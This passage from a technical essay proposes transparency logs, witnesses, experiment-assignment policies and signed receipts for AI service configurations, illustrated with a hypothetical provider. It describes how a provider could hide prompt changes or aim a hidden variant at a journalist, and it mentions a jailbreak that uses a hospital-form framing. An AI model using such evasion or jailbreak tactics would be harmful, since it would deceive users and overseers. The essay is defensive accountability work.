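| Rival labs | Good, apart from shared industry interests | High | Should have none | Competition law, if they exchange secrets | Their own budgets |
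| Universities and civil society | High, unless the provider funds them | Uneven | A few vetted reviewers | A lawsuit could be ruinous | Grants, often short-term |
| AI security institutes | Fair, but they need labs' cooperation | Fair | Well suited | Government secrecy rules | Public budget |
| Regulators | High | Fair | Can demand it where the law allows | Confidentiality and disclosure duties | Public budget |

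It makes sense for a provider such as Fernhill to run its own log. An outside operator could not stop Fernhill from leaving out an entry, and independent witnesses already prevent it from showing different histories to different people. Fernhill could still take the log offline or delay a monitor it dislikes. A mirror solves this, and Chrome's plan requires one for a similar reason, so that monitors can still read the entries elsewhere if one operator's systems fail.

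A contracted infrastructure firm would be a good choice for the mirror and for one of the witnesses. Cloudflare already does comparable work for WhatsApp's key directory, and Meunier and Galicer offer the service to other companies. But such a firm is a weak safeguard as the sole witness. Cloudflare owes its duties to WhatsApp's owner, Meta, and not to users, and Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists reliance on a single honest party among its findings about WhatsApp's AI system. A sole witness is also a single point of failure. During one incident, WhatsApp's directory could not move to new versions until Cloudflare resumed signing. With signatures required from only five of seven witnesses, Fernhill would hardly have noticed such an outage.

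Rival labs can be good witnesses because they have engineers on call and each would benefit from catching another cheating. They might also be lenient with each other, which is a reason to limit how many serve as witnesses. Because a witness sees only hashes, a lab can countersign Wren's log without learning any of Fernhill's secrets. A rival lab should not review escrowed entries, since competitors that exchange confidential product details risk violating competition law.

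Labs could also solve the funding problem. DeBlasio reports that finding enough capacity for certificate logs has been difficult for years because organisations have few incentives to run them. Chrome therefore expects each certificate authority to run a mirror that all the others can use, at least initially. Meiklejohn and colleagues similarly suggest that certificate logs witness each other. AI providers could likewise require any company with a configuration log to witness the others' logs.

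Universities and civil society groups have the least reason to protect a provider, but few of them have staff on call at night to restart a server. A device like ArmoredWitness makes a witness easier to run, and the quorum rule tolerates some downtime. A court or government might try to force a witness to sign a false history, but placing witnesses in several countries makes it harder to force enough of them at once. Legal pressure is a greater worry when a group also reviews escrowed entries, because a court could order it to hand over a provider's secrets, which a group that only runs a witness doesn't hold.

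AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, are the natural reviewers of escrowed entries. Britain's already has staff who evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and handle sensitive results. But an institute that depends on labs for voluntary access may hesitate to accuse one of them, and a new government can change the institute's priorities, so it would be unwise to make it the only reviewer.

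A regulator can demand records and impose penalties, which no other candidate can do. If it acts as a witness, it must make clear that its signature confirms only the log's consistency, or Fernhill may present the signature as approval of Wren. Clients can also require a particular witness in the quorum. If phones required the regulator's signature plus any four others, an honest regulator that had signed copy A would refuse to sign copy B, and the pharmacy line could never reach the phones through a hidden log. However, an outage at the regulator would block every new tree head, so this arrangement suits only a regulator that can keep a server running at weekends.

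Wren's seven witnesses could be one infrastructure firm, two rival labs, two universities or civil society groups in different countries, one AI security institute and one regulator. Fernhill gets no seat because it already signs every tree head as the operator. Requiring five of seven signatures tolerates two corrupt witnesses, so no group with a common interest has more than two seats. If the institute and the regulator answer to the same government, they count as one such group. If both labs stopped signing in a dispute with Fernhill, the other five could keep the log running as long as they all stayed online.

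## How quickly changes must be logged

If the pharmacy line reaches Wren's users on Monday but isn't logged until Thursday, the log is little help, even with seven honest witnesses. Certificate Transparency allowed a delay of about a day, but the reason for allowing it mostly does not apply to AI services.

### Why certificate logs could promise first

An operator can't give an inclusion proof until the entry is in a signed tree. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (Educated Guesswork, 2023) explains that if the operator signed one tree a day, websites would wait 12 hours on average for a certificate with a proof. Certificate authorities were used to issuing certificates in seconds, and a site whose certificate had expired would be unusable during the wait. The original specification by Laurie, Langley and Kasper therefore has the operator immediately return a signed promise of inclusion,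 called an SCT. The operator must then add the certificate within a maximum merge delay, by convention 24 hours (Aas, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, 2025).

Browsers rely on this promise without checking it, and even honest operators sometimes break it. Aas reports several incidents in which important logs exceeded the limit, a failure that can lead browsers to stop trusting a log.

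*Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion among log operators, notes that the specification is inconsistent about whether an operator keeps the promise by signing a new tree head or must also publish it. If signing were enough, an operator could sign late and write an earlier time on the tree head. A configuration log can avoid this by counting an entry as merged only when the operator publishes a tree head with dated witness signatures.

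Newer certificate logs remove most of the delay. Valsorda (2024) announced one implementation, Sunlight, in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*. Sunlight collects submissions for up to a second, adds them to the tree, and only then returns the SCTs. This takes about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 at most. Chrome requires logs with this newer interface to set a maximum merge delay of one minute or less. DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that the minute gives caches and networks time to catch up. McPherrin (2025) announced in *Let's Encrypt Oak Logs going Read-Only* that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt would stop accepting entries to its older logs in December 2025.

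### Three rules for an AI service

Fernhill's deployment system logs each configuration before serving it. The system submits an entry, waits for a tree head with enough witness signatures, and then sends the servers the configuration with its inclusion proof. The servers do not load a configuration without an inclusion proof. Similarly, Valsorda's keyserver saves a user's new key only once the key is in the log, and collecting witness signatures adds less than a second.

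With Tessera's default settings, the wait would be somewhat longer, about 20 seconds. According to Debian's copy of the source file *append_lifecycle.go*, Tessera groups new entries for up to a quarter of a second, publishes a tree head every ten seconds, and gives witnesses five seconds to reply. Updating the tree adds a few more seconds. OpenAI took two days to roll out its GPT-4o update in April 2025, so a 20-second wait would add little delay. Fernhill can also log a planned change hours ahead, because the entry includes a start time.

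Fernhill could start serving the change at once and sign a promise to log it within, say, an hour. Certificate authorities get this kind of promise from a log operator, often a separate company, and browsers receive a copy. If Fernhill runs its own log, it makes the promise to itself, so the promise is useful only if an outsider, such as the operator of the mirror, holds a copy and can later show that Fernhill broke it.

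Abraham and Bucknall propose **logging changes afterwards, within a deadline**, for prompts, classifiers and routing, but they do not specify the deadline. This rule is the easiest to adopt and the weakest. Fernhill could see how users react to a change before logging it, and if it withdrew the change before the deadline, it might be tempted to leave the change out of the log.

Deadlines can also be missed by accident. The certificate authority certSIGN had 48 hours to get its certificates logged, but its software kept retrying failed submissions with no time limit, so some SCTs came too late. Mozilla Bugzilla's *certSIGN* adds that the authority's automated checks did not cover the delay, which made the problem harder to detect.

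AI services should normally have to log a change before serving it, since the wait is so short. A deadline still makes sense for changes nobody intended, such as when a bug alters a setting. Fernhill can't log such a change in advance, but it can be required to log it within a day of discovering it, with its best estimate of when the change began.

### How long a change can stay out of sight

Once Fernhill submits an entry, the longest time before an outsider can see it is:

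visibility time = merge delay + witnessing interval + monitor polling interval

In the worst case, the entry just misses a tree head, the tree head just misses a round of witness signatures, and the signed tree head comes out just after the monitor has checked.

| Design | Merge delay | Witnessing interval | Polling interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate-style limit, slow monitor | 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 49 hours |
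| Certificate-style limit, fast monitor | 24 hours | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 24 hours 11 minutes |
| Fast log, fast monitor | 1 minute | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |

An unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt was live for a few hours in May 2025, and old instructions were live for 16 hours that July. With a 24-hour merge delay, xAI could have removed both before its log had to show either. With the 12-minute design, monitors would have received the May edit by about 3:27 a.m. if the deployment system had submitted the full text. Anthropic left a line in Claude Code's prompt for four days in April 2026, long enough for any of the three designs to have shown it before it was removed.

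Certificate logs usually add new certificates much faster than their limit requires. *Postcertificates for Revocation Transparency* (2022) measured how long new certificates took to appear in the most active logs and in the records of Censys, a company that monitors them. Both times were well within the maximum merge delay for every log. But the limit matters more than the average, because a dishonest operator can use the full 24 hours without breaking any rule.

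The formula counts from submission, but users care about how long a change has been live. If Fernhill logs a change before serving it, merging and witnessing finish before any user is affected, so only the ten-minute polling interval remains. If Fernhill may log a change up to 24 hours after making it, the 12 minutes become 24 hours and 12 minutes.

Polling more often is therefore the best way to save time. A tree head with seven witness signatures is roughly a kilobyte, so a monitor that fetched one every minute would download less than 2 megabytes a day, plus any new entries.

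Even when a change is logged quickly, someone still has to respond to it. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome's software checks certificate logs in near real time, while its engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. Similarly, a harmful prompt published at 3:15 a.m. could sit in the log until morning unless a monitor's software raises an alarm.

### Dozens of changes a day

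The changes that large providers announce are infrequent enough to log by hand. OpenAI updated the model behind `chat-latest` four times between June and November 2026, six to nine weeks apart. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted one to four published prompt updates for each of six Claude models. Anthropic released a prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5 on October 15, 2025, and changed it at least twice in about three months. Willison (2025) records an addition on November 19, and Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, mentions a version dated January 18.

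New models often come with new system prompts. Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Opus 4.7 came with an updated system prompt on April 16, 2026, ten weeks after Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Release notes* list changes to Claude's memory feature on August 25, 2026, and two new models a week later.

These figures are a lower bound because they leave out most changes to routing rules, thresholds and server software. Those changes probably happen far more often, but large providers do not appear to publish how often. A log should therefore be able to handle hundreds of changes a day, like the 400 assumed for Fernhill.

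Fernhill can safely cover several entries with one tree head. Anthropic's November 19 addition, for example, went into two models' prompts, so it would have needed two entries but only one tree head. Combining several changes into one entry is not safe, because a daily summary would omit a prompt that Fernhill introduced at noon and withdrew at 12:05.

The witnesses can handle the request rate. Valsorda's listing in the public directory of logs gives his keyserver a budget of 1,440 witness requests a day, or one a minute. If Fernhill created a separate tree head for each of its 400 changes and also re-signed an unchanged tree head every ten minutes, each witness would receive at most 544 requests a day, apart from retries.

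Automatic rollbacks also need an entry. Suppose Fernhill's software detects a jump in errors after the switch to prompt version 43 and restores version 42. Entry 214 then describes the old configuration with a new start time. The software can prepare this entry in advance and fill in the time, so logging keeps the faulty prompt live for only about 20 seconds longer. If the software switched between versions every minute for an hour, it would add 60 entries (1.2 megabytes), which customers who got erratic answers during that hour would want to see.

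### When the log is down

Any log will sometimes be unavailable. Sigstore aims for 99.5% availability for its public log, which allows 44 hours of downtime a year. Chrome requires certificate logs to be available at least 99% of the time, which allows about 22 hours of downtime in three months. Galicer and colleagues note that publishing more often makes each update smaller but requires higher availability.

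Outages matter more with Sunlight's approach, because an operator that holds submissions until they are in the tree cannot respond to an outage by promising to add them later. When Laurie raised this in reply to Valsorda's announcement, Valsorda answered that an authority can submit to another log. Fernhill could also run a second log, but monitors would then have to combine two histories to find the current configuration.

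Fernhill doesn't need to shut Wren down during a log outage, because its current configuration is already logged. Only new changes have to wait. At 400 changes a day, a four-hour outage would delay about 67 of them, which is a nuisance but not an emergency. These delays also give Fernhill a reason to keep the log working.

The same rule should apply when too few witnesses reply. By default, Tessera does not publish a tree head without the required signatures. It has an option to publish anyway, but its developers describe this in the source code as a temporary aid for early adopters that they intend to disable or remove. A provider that turned this option on could bypass its witnesses by waiting for, or causing, an outage.

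The exception is an urgent safety fix, which Fernhill can deploy while the log is down if it signs a promise to log the change later. Fernhill signs the entry and sends it to the mirror's operator and an outside reviewer, then deploys the fix once both have returned signed, dated acknowledgements. When the log recovers, Fernhill has to add the entry, with its original start time, before making any ordinary change. If the entry never appears, the operator and the reviewer have the signed copies as evidence.

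### Fixes that could help attackers

Publishing a safety fix immediately can reveal the weakness it repairs. Suppose a researcher tells Fernhill on December 10 that Wren will explain how to make a poison if the request looks like a hospital form. Retraining the classifier will take weeks, so Fernhill adds a prompt line telling Wren to refuse such forms. Anyone who read that line in the log could try the trick on other companies' models, or on Wren's API if Fernhill had not yet fixed it there.

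Fernhill can commit to the change now and disclose the text later:

1. It stores the new prompt and a random salt in two places, and gives copies to the escrow reviewers.
2. It logs an entry with the salted hash, an emergency label and a disclosure date of January 9, 30 days later.
3. It waits for the countersigned tree head and deploys the prompt.
4. By January 9, it logs the text and the salt, so that anyone can check them against the December hash.

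Storing the text has to come first, and Valsorda's keyserver likewise saves each original key before logging its hash.

The entry includes the disclosure date, so a monitor's software can detect a missed deadline. The reviewers should also confirm within a day that the change is a safety fix. Otherwise Fernhill could label its pharmacy line an emergency and hide it for a month. Thirty days seems long enough to retrain a classifier and warn other providers, though Apple allows itself 90 to publish the software it logs for its AI servers. If Fernhill needs longer, the reviewers could approve one extension, which would also go in the log.

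Attackers can still see that Wren's prompt changed on December 10, and they may test Wren to find out why. Fernhill could prevent this only by hiding the entry itself, but then nobody could hold Fernhill to the disclosure date.

### Old entries that still verify

Entry 212's inclusion proof could mislead a customer after entry 213 replaced that entry, and it can also mislead Fernhill's own servers. If Fernhill restores a server in January from a mid-November backup, the server loads prompt version 42 with a genuine proof and starts answering questions. Someone could also do this deliberately to bring back a withdrawn prompt. Auditors found freshness flaws in WhatsApp's AI system too.

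One remedy is explicit replacement. Before a server loads entry 212, it obtains a recent tree head and checks that no later entry for Wren has replaced it. This works only if the operator keeps signing tree heads even when nothing changes. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, argues that a certificate log whose tree head is older than the maximum merge delay breaks the rules as much as an offline log does. Tessera re-signs an unchanged tree head every ten minutes by default, while Valsorda's keyserver does so once a day to reduce the load on witnesses. Ten minutes is better for a configuration log, because with daily signing a customer who sees a 23-hour-old tree head can't tell whether Fernhill has made no changes or is withholding them.

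The other remedy is to give each entry an expiry date. If entries last seven days, the restored server rejects entry 212 using only its clock. Fernhill then has to log a renewal for every configuration it wants to keep, which adds 40 entries a day if it renews all 40 services daily.

An entry's lifetime has to be longer than any likely outage, or Wren will stop working when its entry expires. With daily renewal, a seven-day entry always has at least six days left, so Wren would keep running even if all 44 hours of a year's expected downtime came at once, whereas a one-day lifetime would not be enough. Fernhill can use both remedies by requiring a recent tree head whenever the log is up and letting a server that restarts during an outage reload its last configuration if its entry has not expired.

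## Logging experiments, staged rollouts and per-customer settings

So far, Wren's consumer app has had one configuration at a time. Real services often run several at once, and a log can record that honestly. Fernhill kept two histories, and this split view hid the pharmacy line from the regulator. If Fernhill had logged both prompts in one history and stated which region got which, the regulator could have read the line too. Each prompt would then have belonged to a variant, meaning one of several configurations deliberately live at the same time. The log has to record what each variant contains and who gets it.

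### How providers divide their users

In an A/B test, a provider gives a random group of users a changed configuration and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of ChatGPT users before it launches a model update, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and patterns of use. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong, it also planned an opt-in "alpha" testing phase for some launches. OpenAI was already using Statsig's testing platform when it bought the company in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*.

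Such platforms usually pick the groups by hashing. In the method described in Statsig's *How Evaluation Works*, the software hashes each user's ID together with a salt specific to the experiment, divides the result by 10,000 and uses the remainder as the user's bucket. A test on 1% of users takes 100 of the 10,000 buckets, and a user stays in the same bucket for the whole test.

A staged rollout starts with a small share of users and grows. VanHaren, writing for Statsig, explains that a 30% rollout covers the first 30% of user buckets, so nobody loses the new version when the share rises to 40%. Repeated experiments use random buckets instead, so each experiment reaches different people.

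Providers also roll back changes in stages. OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o from free accounts overnight and expected to finish with paying users later on April 29, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). In the meantime, free and paying users had different models under the same name. Such mixed periods may become more common, since Anthropic promised in April 2026 to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less capable.

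A holdback keeps a new feature from a few users so that the company can measure its long-term effect. Google's *Understand Chrome Variations* gives the example of Chrome's photo picker. Users with the picker shared many more images at first, but the increase shrank considerably over the six-month holdback.

Settings can also differ by region, subscription tier and business customer, as with Microsoft's default content filter for OpenAI's models on Azure. Camargo points out that the same weights can behave differently across these groups if the software around them differs.

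A test can also confuse people who aren't in it. In April 2026, Anthropic tested a change to its subscription plans on about 2% of new signups, but changed its landing page and documentation for everyone. After it restored the pages, Willison (2026) wondered in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* whether the test was still running invisibly. A log entry with the test's start date, end date and share of signups would have answered his question.

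### One entry per variant and a policy for who gets it

Suppose Fernhill wants to test a prompt that asks Wren for shorter answers. It logs the current configuration as entry 230 and the one with the new prompt as entry 231, each in full. It then logs an assignment policy, which states who gets which:

```
{
  "policy": "wren-short-answers",
  "applies_to": "wren/consumer-app/eu/free",
  "reason": "Test whether users prefer shorter answers",
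  "eligible": "all adult accounts",
  "eligible_count": 2000000,
  "unit": "account",
  "variants": [
    { "entry": 230, "buckets": "0-9899" },
    { "entry": 231, "buckets": "9900-9999" }
  ],
  "starts": "2027-01-11T09:00:00Z",
  "ends": "2027-02-08T09:00:00Z",
  "then": 230
}
```

About 20,000 people get short answers for four weeks, and then everyone returns to the configuration in entry 230. If Fernhill has a verifiable map, the leaf for Wren holds the hash of the policy, so a customer who looks up that name learns that two configurations are live.

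Browser makers already keep records much like this one. Mozilla's *DesktopNimbusExperiment*, the format for Firefox experiments, has fields for the bucket range, each branch's share, the eligibility rule, the languages covered, and a public name and description. A configuration log needs both the bucket range and the branch shares. One of Mozilla's sample records enrols 100 of 10,000 buckets and splits them equally between two branches, so a reader who saw only the split might think that half of all users got the change, when 0.5% did. Mozilla expects the start and end dates to be empty in the records that Firefox downloads, but Fernhill has to fill them in, because otherwise an "experiment" could run forever.

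Every change to the policy needs its own entry, including expanding a rollout from 1% to 10% or stopping it early. Ojewale and colleagues show why in their mortgage example. The bank put its assistant behind a feature flag, a switch that turned it on for only some customers, and investigators needed to know how the bank had set that flag when the customer used the assistant.

Overlapping experiments are the hardest to log. If Fernhill runs ten tests at once, each with two versions of a different setting, users can have any of 1,024 configurations. Logging them all would take only about 20 megabytes, but hardly anyone would read them. Giving each test a separate range of the same set of buckets is better, because each user is then in at most one test. Where tests have to overlap, the policy should name the permitted combinations, and Fernhill should log each as a separate variant.

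### Making the assignment checkable

The policy promises a random draw, but Fernhill could still assign people to buckets by hand. If Fernhill publishes the seed (the salt used in the hash), Alice can hash her account ID with it and confirm her bucket. If Fernhill wants to keep the seed secret during the test, it can log a hash commitment at the start and reveal the seed at the end.

Neither method is enough, because Fernhill can choose the seed. To put one particular person into a 1% variant, it needs to try only about 100 seeds. To put three particular people into it, Fernhill needs to try about a million, which takes roughly a second on a laptop. The seed therefore has to include a number that Fernhill cannot predict when it logs the policy, such as the next output of a public randomness beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule.

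With a public seed, anyone who knows Alice's account ID can also work out which variant she has. A verifiable random function (VRF) avoids this. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)*, describe it as the public-key version of a keyed hash. Only the holder of the secret key can compute the result, but anyone with the public key can check it. For Wren, the draw would go as follows:

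1. Fernhill logs the policy, its VRF public key and the time of the beacon output it will use.
2. Once witnesses have signed the tree head, the beacon publishes its number.
3. Fernhill computes the VRF of that number, the policy's name and Alice's account ID, and takes the remainder after dividing by 10,000 as her bucket.
4. It sends her the VRF's output and proof. Her app checks them against the logged key, and checks that the policy assigns that bucket to her variant.

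Fernhill could still cancel tests and draw again until a chosen person landed in the 1%, but that would take about 100 attempts on average, and the log would show all of them. It could also wait until after the draw and give a new account an ID that falls in the 1%. Alice's app can prevent that by contributing its own random number.

Chrome downloads the list of experiments and assigns itself to groups on the user's device, using a random number stored there. This works for features that run in the browser. Wren's prompt is on Fernhill's servers, however, so the app would have to report its group, and the server could ignore the report. The VRF has the same problem, since a correct bucket does not prove that Fernhill served the matching variant. Proving that requires some link between the answer and the log entry.

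Checkable assignment also reduces privacy. To check her draw, Alice needs an identifier that stays the same throughout the test, even if she would rather use Wren without an account. The set of groups she is assigned to can also help identify her. A critic of Chrome complained to The Register (2020) that the experiment data Chrome sends to Google could let the company recognise people who had not logged in. Google replied that the combined groups Chrome sends are non-identifying. Chromium's *entropy state* code allows only 8,000 possible values, just under 13 bits, for the random number that determines these groups.

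Both sides were partly right. Among billions of browsers, a very large number share each of the 8,000 values. But if 50 computers share an office's internet address, there is more than a 99% chance that a given computer's value differs from all the others. Fernhill should therefore send each proof only to the user concerned, and use separate identifiers for separate tests so that nobody can link the tests.

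### Settings for business customers

Suppose a hospital chain, Marlow, buys access to Wren for its doctors. The doctors often ask about overdoses, so Fernhill raises their blocking threshold to 0.97. Marlow wants proof of its settings but doesn't want to announce that it is a customer.

Outsiders could work out the name "Marlow" from its hash, because company names, like thresholds, are easy to guess. Goldberg and colleagues note that a VRF prevents this kind of guessing. Fernhill computes the VRF of "Marlow, 1" for the hospital's first entry, "Marlow, 2" for the second, and so on, and uses the results as blinded identifiers. Outsiders cannot recognise the customer or tell that two entries belong together. Marlow receives the VRF proof for each identifier, so it knows which entries are its own. If it has three, it can ask for the fourth identifier and a proof from the verifiable map that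 the leaf there is empty. An empty leaf means that Fernhill has not logged a newer entry for Marlow under that numbering.

Fernhill encrypts the settings so that only Marlow can open them, pads them to a standard length, and logs the hash of the encrypted file. Marlow decrypts the file and compares the settings with its contract. Unlike an ordinary user of Wren, a hospital that agreed to 0.97 can recognise 0.80 as wrong.

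The public still has an interest in knowing how often Fernhill relaxes its safety settings. It makes sense to also show these entries to the escrow reviewers and to publish how many customers have a raised threshold.

Marlow also writes its own prompts, for instance to make Wren follow the hospital's guidelines. Fernhill should leave these out of its log because they are confidential to Marlow, Marlow may change them at any time, and Fernhill cannot vouch for the reasons. To a doctor, though, they are as much a part of the configuration as Fernhill's settings. Marlow can keep its own log in which each entry identifies the Fernhill entry it builds on, so that an investigator can tell which company made a change. The threshold of 0.97 belongs in Fernhill's log, even though Marlow asked for it, because Fernhill operates the classifier.

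### A variant aimed at one person

The worst use of an assignment policy would be to disguise targeting as research. Say a journalist in Utrecht is investigating Fernhill. Fernhill logs a "tone experiment" that prompts Wren to describe lawsuits against the company as minor. The eligible accounts are those opened in Utrecht on March 3, 2024, with the language set to Frisian, and only the journalist has one. Every proof verifies, and everything in the entry is true except the label "tone experiment".

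A **minimum group size** makes this harder. If each variant has to reach at least 10,000 active accounts, Fernhill must give the lawsuit line to thousands of other people, any of whom may notice it. That minimum seems workable for a service with millions of users, though a small provider would need a lower one. The count should include only accounts used in the past month, or Fernhill could fill the group with dormant ones. Outsiders cannot verify the count, so a reviewer has to compare it with Fernhill's records.

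The floor must also apply to combinations of tests, since several large groups can have a tiny overlap. Chromium's *limited entropy randomization* (2024) describes such a rule, under which the browser rejects the whole list of experiments if the rarest combination of groups falls below a set probability. Chromium's code had only a placeholder for this limit, awaiting launch values. For a floor of 10,000 among Wren's 2 million eligible users, the limit would be 1 in 200. The 1% test of short answers could then overlap with one 50/50 test but no others, because that combination already has a probability of exactly 1 in 200.

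A **cap on the number of variants**, perhaps ten for each name in the map, keeps the list short enough for monitors to read. The cap alone does little to prevent targeting, because one of the ten variants could have a single user while the others have many.

A ban on **assignment by identity** restricts eligibility criteria to a short public list of attributes, such as region, tier, language and app version. The list excludes names, email addresses, employers and past conversations. Without the ban, Fernhill could hide the journalist among 9,999 people whose answers hardly change. Camargo describes a broader, hypothetical danger, in which a provider steers people more strongly if their profiles suggest they are receptive. Such a group could number in the millions and easily satisfy a size limit, so only the ban would exclude it.

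Two loopholes remain. Fernhill could give everyone the same prompt but include a line that applies only to a user who mentions a certain name. Rules about groups would not prevent this, but publishing the full prompt would reveal it. If the condition were in a secret routing rule, the escrow reviewers would have to find it. Fernhill could also invent a business customer and apply that customer's private settings to the journalist's account. To prevent that, private entries should carry the customer's signature and never apply to consumer accounts.

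### The chance of seeing a hidden variant

A provider that ignores these rules can leave the variant out of the log altogether. Users may still come across it. If Fernhill serves it at random to a share p of users, the probability that at least one of n independent observers gets it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 1 − (1 − p)^n to reach 95%, n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). If p is 1%, that minimum is 298.1, so 299 observers are needed.

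| Share of users with the hidden variant | Observers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The calculation assumes that every observer who gets the variant recognises it. To do so, observers need something to compare, ideally a reliable identifier of the configuration behind each answer, which they can look up in the log. A signed receipt is meant to provide this identifier. Without it, observers have to ask Wren the same questions and compare the answers, which vary even when the configuration is the same. If only one in five people who got the variant would recognise it, the number of observers needed rises from 299 to 1,497.

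The observers must also be assigned variants independently. One person who asks 299 questions counts as one observer if Fernhill assigns variants by account, and 299 colleagues at the same company count as one if it assigns them by company. Observers must also be eligible for the variant and look while the test is running. If the variant is limited to free accounts in Europe and only 100 of the 299 observers have such an account, the chance that anyone sees it falls to 63%.

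None of this works for a variant aimed at specific people. Suppose Fernhill picks 200 of its 10 million users. A random panel of 299 users has a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance would require a panel of about 150,000. If Fernhill recognises the panel's accounts and avoids them, no panel of any size will include a targeted user. The journalist could compare her answers with a colleague's, but only if she already suspected something. Concealing the sender of each request from Fernhill's servers would protect her better, because the servers could not tell which requests were hers.

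## Signed receipts that tie an answer to a log entry

The log shows Alice which configurations of Wren are live, but not which one produced the answer on her screen. During Fernhill's test of shorter answers, two configurations are live for accounts like hers. A receipt is a signed statement, returned with the answer, that identifies the log entry for the configuration said to have produced it.

Suppose Alice asks Wren about her blood pressure tablets on January 14, 2027, and gets an unusually short answer. Her app receives this receipt with it, again with shortened, made-up hashes:

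```
{
  "issuer": "fernhill",
  "name": "wren/consumer-app/eu/free",
  "entry": 231,
  "entry_hash": "sha256:5d1e...",
  "variant": "wren-short-answers/9900-9999",
  "nonce": "q8Zt...",
  "request": "sha256:77ab...",
  "answer": "sha256:c02f...",
  "time": "2027-01-14T18:22:07Z",
  "tree_head": { "size": 18112, "root": "sha256:e3f0..." },
  "key": "receipts-2027-01",
  "signature": "Mb4x..."
}
```

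The nonce is a random number that Alice's app generated for this one request. The variant field gives the bucket range that everyone in the test group shares, so it doesn't reveal her own bucket.

### Checking a receipt

No standard for such receipts exists yet. The first five checks below follow *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), one of several drafts that individuals submitted to the IETF in 2026. Anyone can write such a draft, and it has no IETF endorsement or formal status.

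1. The app looks up the key `receipts-2027-01` in a list it already holds for Fernhill. It can't use a key enclosed with the receipt, because an impostor could enclose one too.
2. It verifies the signature.
3. It compares the nonce with the one it sent. A mismatch means that someone may have replayed an old answer with its genuine receipt.
4. It compares the time with its own clock. Flores recommends rejecting anything more than 300 seconds off.
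5. It hashes the request it sent and the answer it received, and compares both. A wrong answer hash means that someone altered the text on the way. Flores treats a wrong request hash only as a warning, since a company's gateway may add instructions for good reasons.
6. It checks that enough witnesses signed the tree head, and that an inclusion proof leads from entry 231 to its root.
7. It reads entry 231 and the assignment policy, and checks that the policy was in force on January 14 and that Alice's draw put her in buckets 9900 to 9999.

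Alice now has an explanation for the short answer: according to Fernhill, she is in the test.

### What a valid receipt proves

All seven checks can pass even when the receipt is false. Fernhill could use the hidden line about lawsuits when answering the journalist in Utrecht, then sign a receipt naming entry 230, which doesn't contain that line. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) rejects signed receipts because the signer is the party whose cheating the user wants to detect.

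Flores accepts the point but argues that Fernhill can't deny a signed claim as easily as an unsigned one, especially since the person it deceived keeps a copy. This property, called non-repudiation, matters most when the receipt conflicts with other evidence. If a receipt names an entry that isn't in the log, Fernhill has signed an admission that it served an unlogged configuration. If two receipts have the same nonce and answer but name different entries, at least one is false. A receipt for entry 231 dated February 20, after the test's logged end, would show that either the receipt or the log is wrong. And if a former employee later produced the lawsuit line, the journalist would have a false statement signed by Fernhill rather than only a disputed memory.

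Receipts are probably better at exposing mistakes than lies, provided the server generating the answer identifies the log entry by hashing the configuration it has loaded. When Anthropic's routing system sent some requests to the wrong servers in August 2025, receipts from those servers could have revealed the error on the first day. If the router had instead filled in the log entry for the intended configuration, the receipts would have looked normal. Receipts would not have exposed the compiler bug of the same month, because the servers were running the software Anthropic intended.

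Fernhill could also avoid signing a lie by sending no receipt. Flores therefore has providers declare in advance whether they sign every response. If a provider declares that it does, the user's software treats a missing signature as a failure. This declaration belongs in the configuration log, where Fernhill can't quietly withdraw it.

Auditors who look only at stored receipts have a harder time detecting omissions. Kamimura wants to use Merkle proofs and sequence numbers to show that a set of records is complete, but Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, points out that these methods can't reveal a receipt that the issuer never submitted. Alice can detect that omission because she knows she got an answer.

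### Streamed answers and answers from several models

Wren displays its answers word by word, but Fernhill can't sign the whole text until it is finished, so Flores splits the receipt in two. The first part arrives before any text and covers everything except the answer, so the app can refuse a response with the wrong nonce or an unknown key before showing any of it. The second part arrives at the end and covers the full text. If it never arrives, the app reports an incomplete answer, which could mean an attack or a dropped connection. The app also has to reject any text that arrives after the second part, because no signature covers it.

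*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) adds a byte count and a completion mark to the final signed record. The client computes the hash from the bytes it decrypted itself instead of relying on the record for it.

Several models may contribute to one answer. If they all belong to one Wren configuration, a single entry covers them, since it includes the routing rules and classifiers. If Wren calls a separate search assistant with its own entries, the receipt should list those too. Tsyrulnikov's format can't do this, because it allows only one model per receipt.

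When other companies are involved, each can sign its own step. In an example from *AEX* (2026), a proxy signs the hashes of the request before and after rewriting it, the provider signs its streamed output, and a gateway records how it turned the stream into a single response. The hospital chain Marlow could use the same method to show what its gateway added to a doctor's question.

Flores explains how receipts also constrain a reseller that takes orders for an expensive model but uses a cheap one. The reseller can't forge the expensive model's receipt. It can either pass on the cheap model's receipt, which names the wrong model, or pass on no receipt, which the app treats as a failure if the provider has promised to sign everything.

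### Size, speed and stolen keys

With full-length hashes, Alice's receipt takes up about 700 bytes. The inclusion proof adds at most 480 bytes for a log of 18,112 entries, and her app can reuse it for later answers under the same entry and tree head. The signature is 64 bytes in the common Ed25519 scheme. An ordinary processor core can make tens of thousands of these signatures a second. A billion answers a day is about 11,600 a second, so signing them would take a large provider very little computing power.

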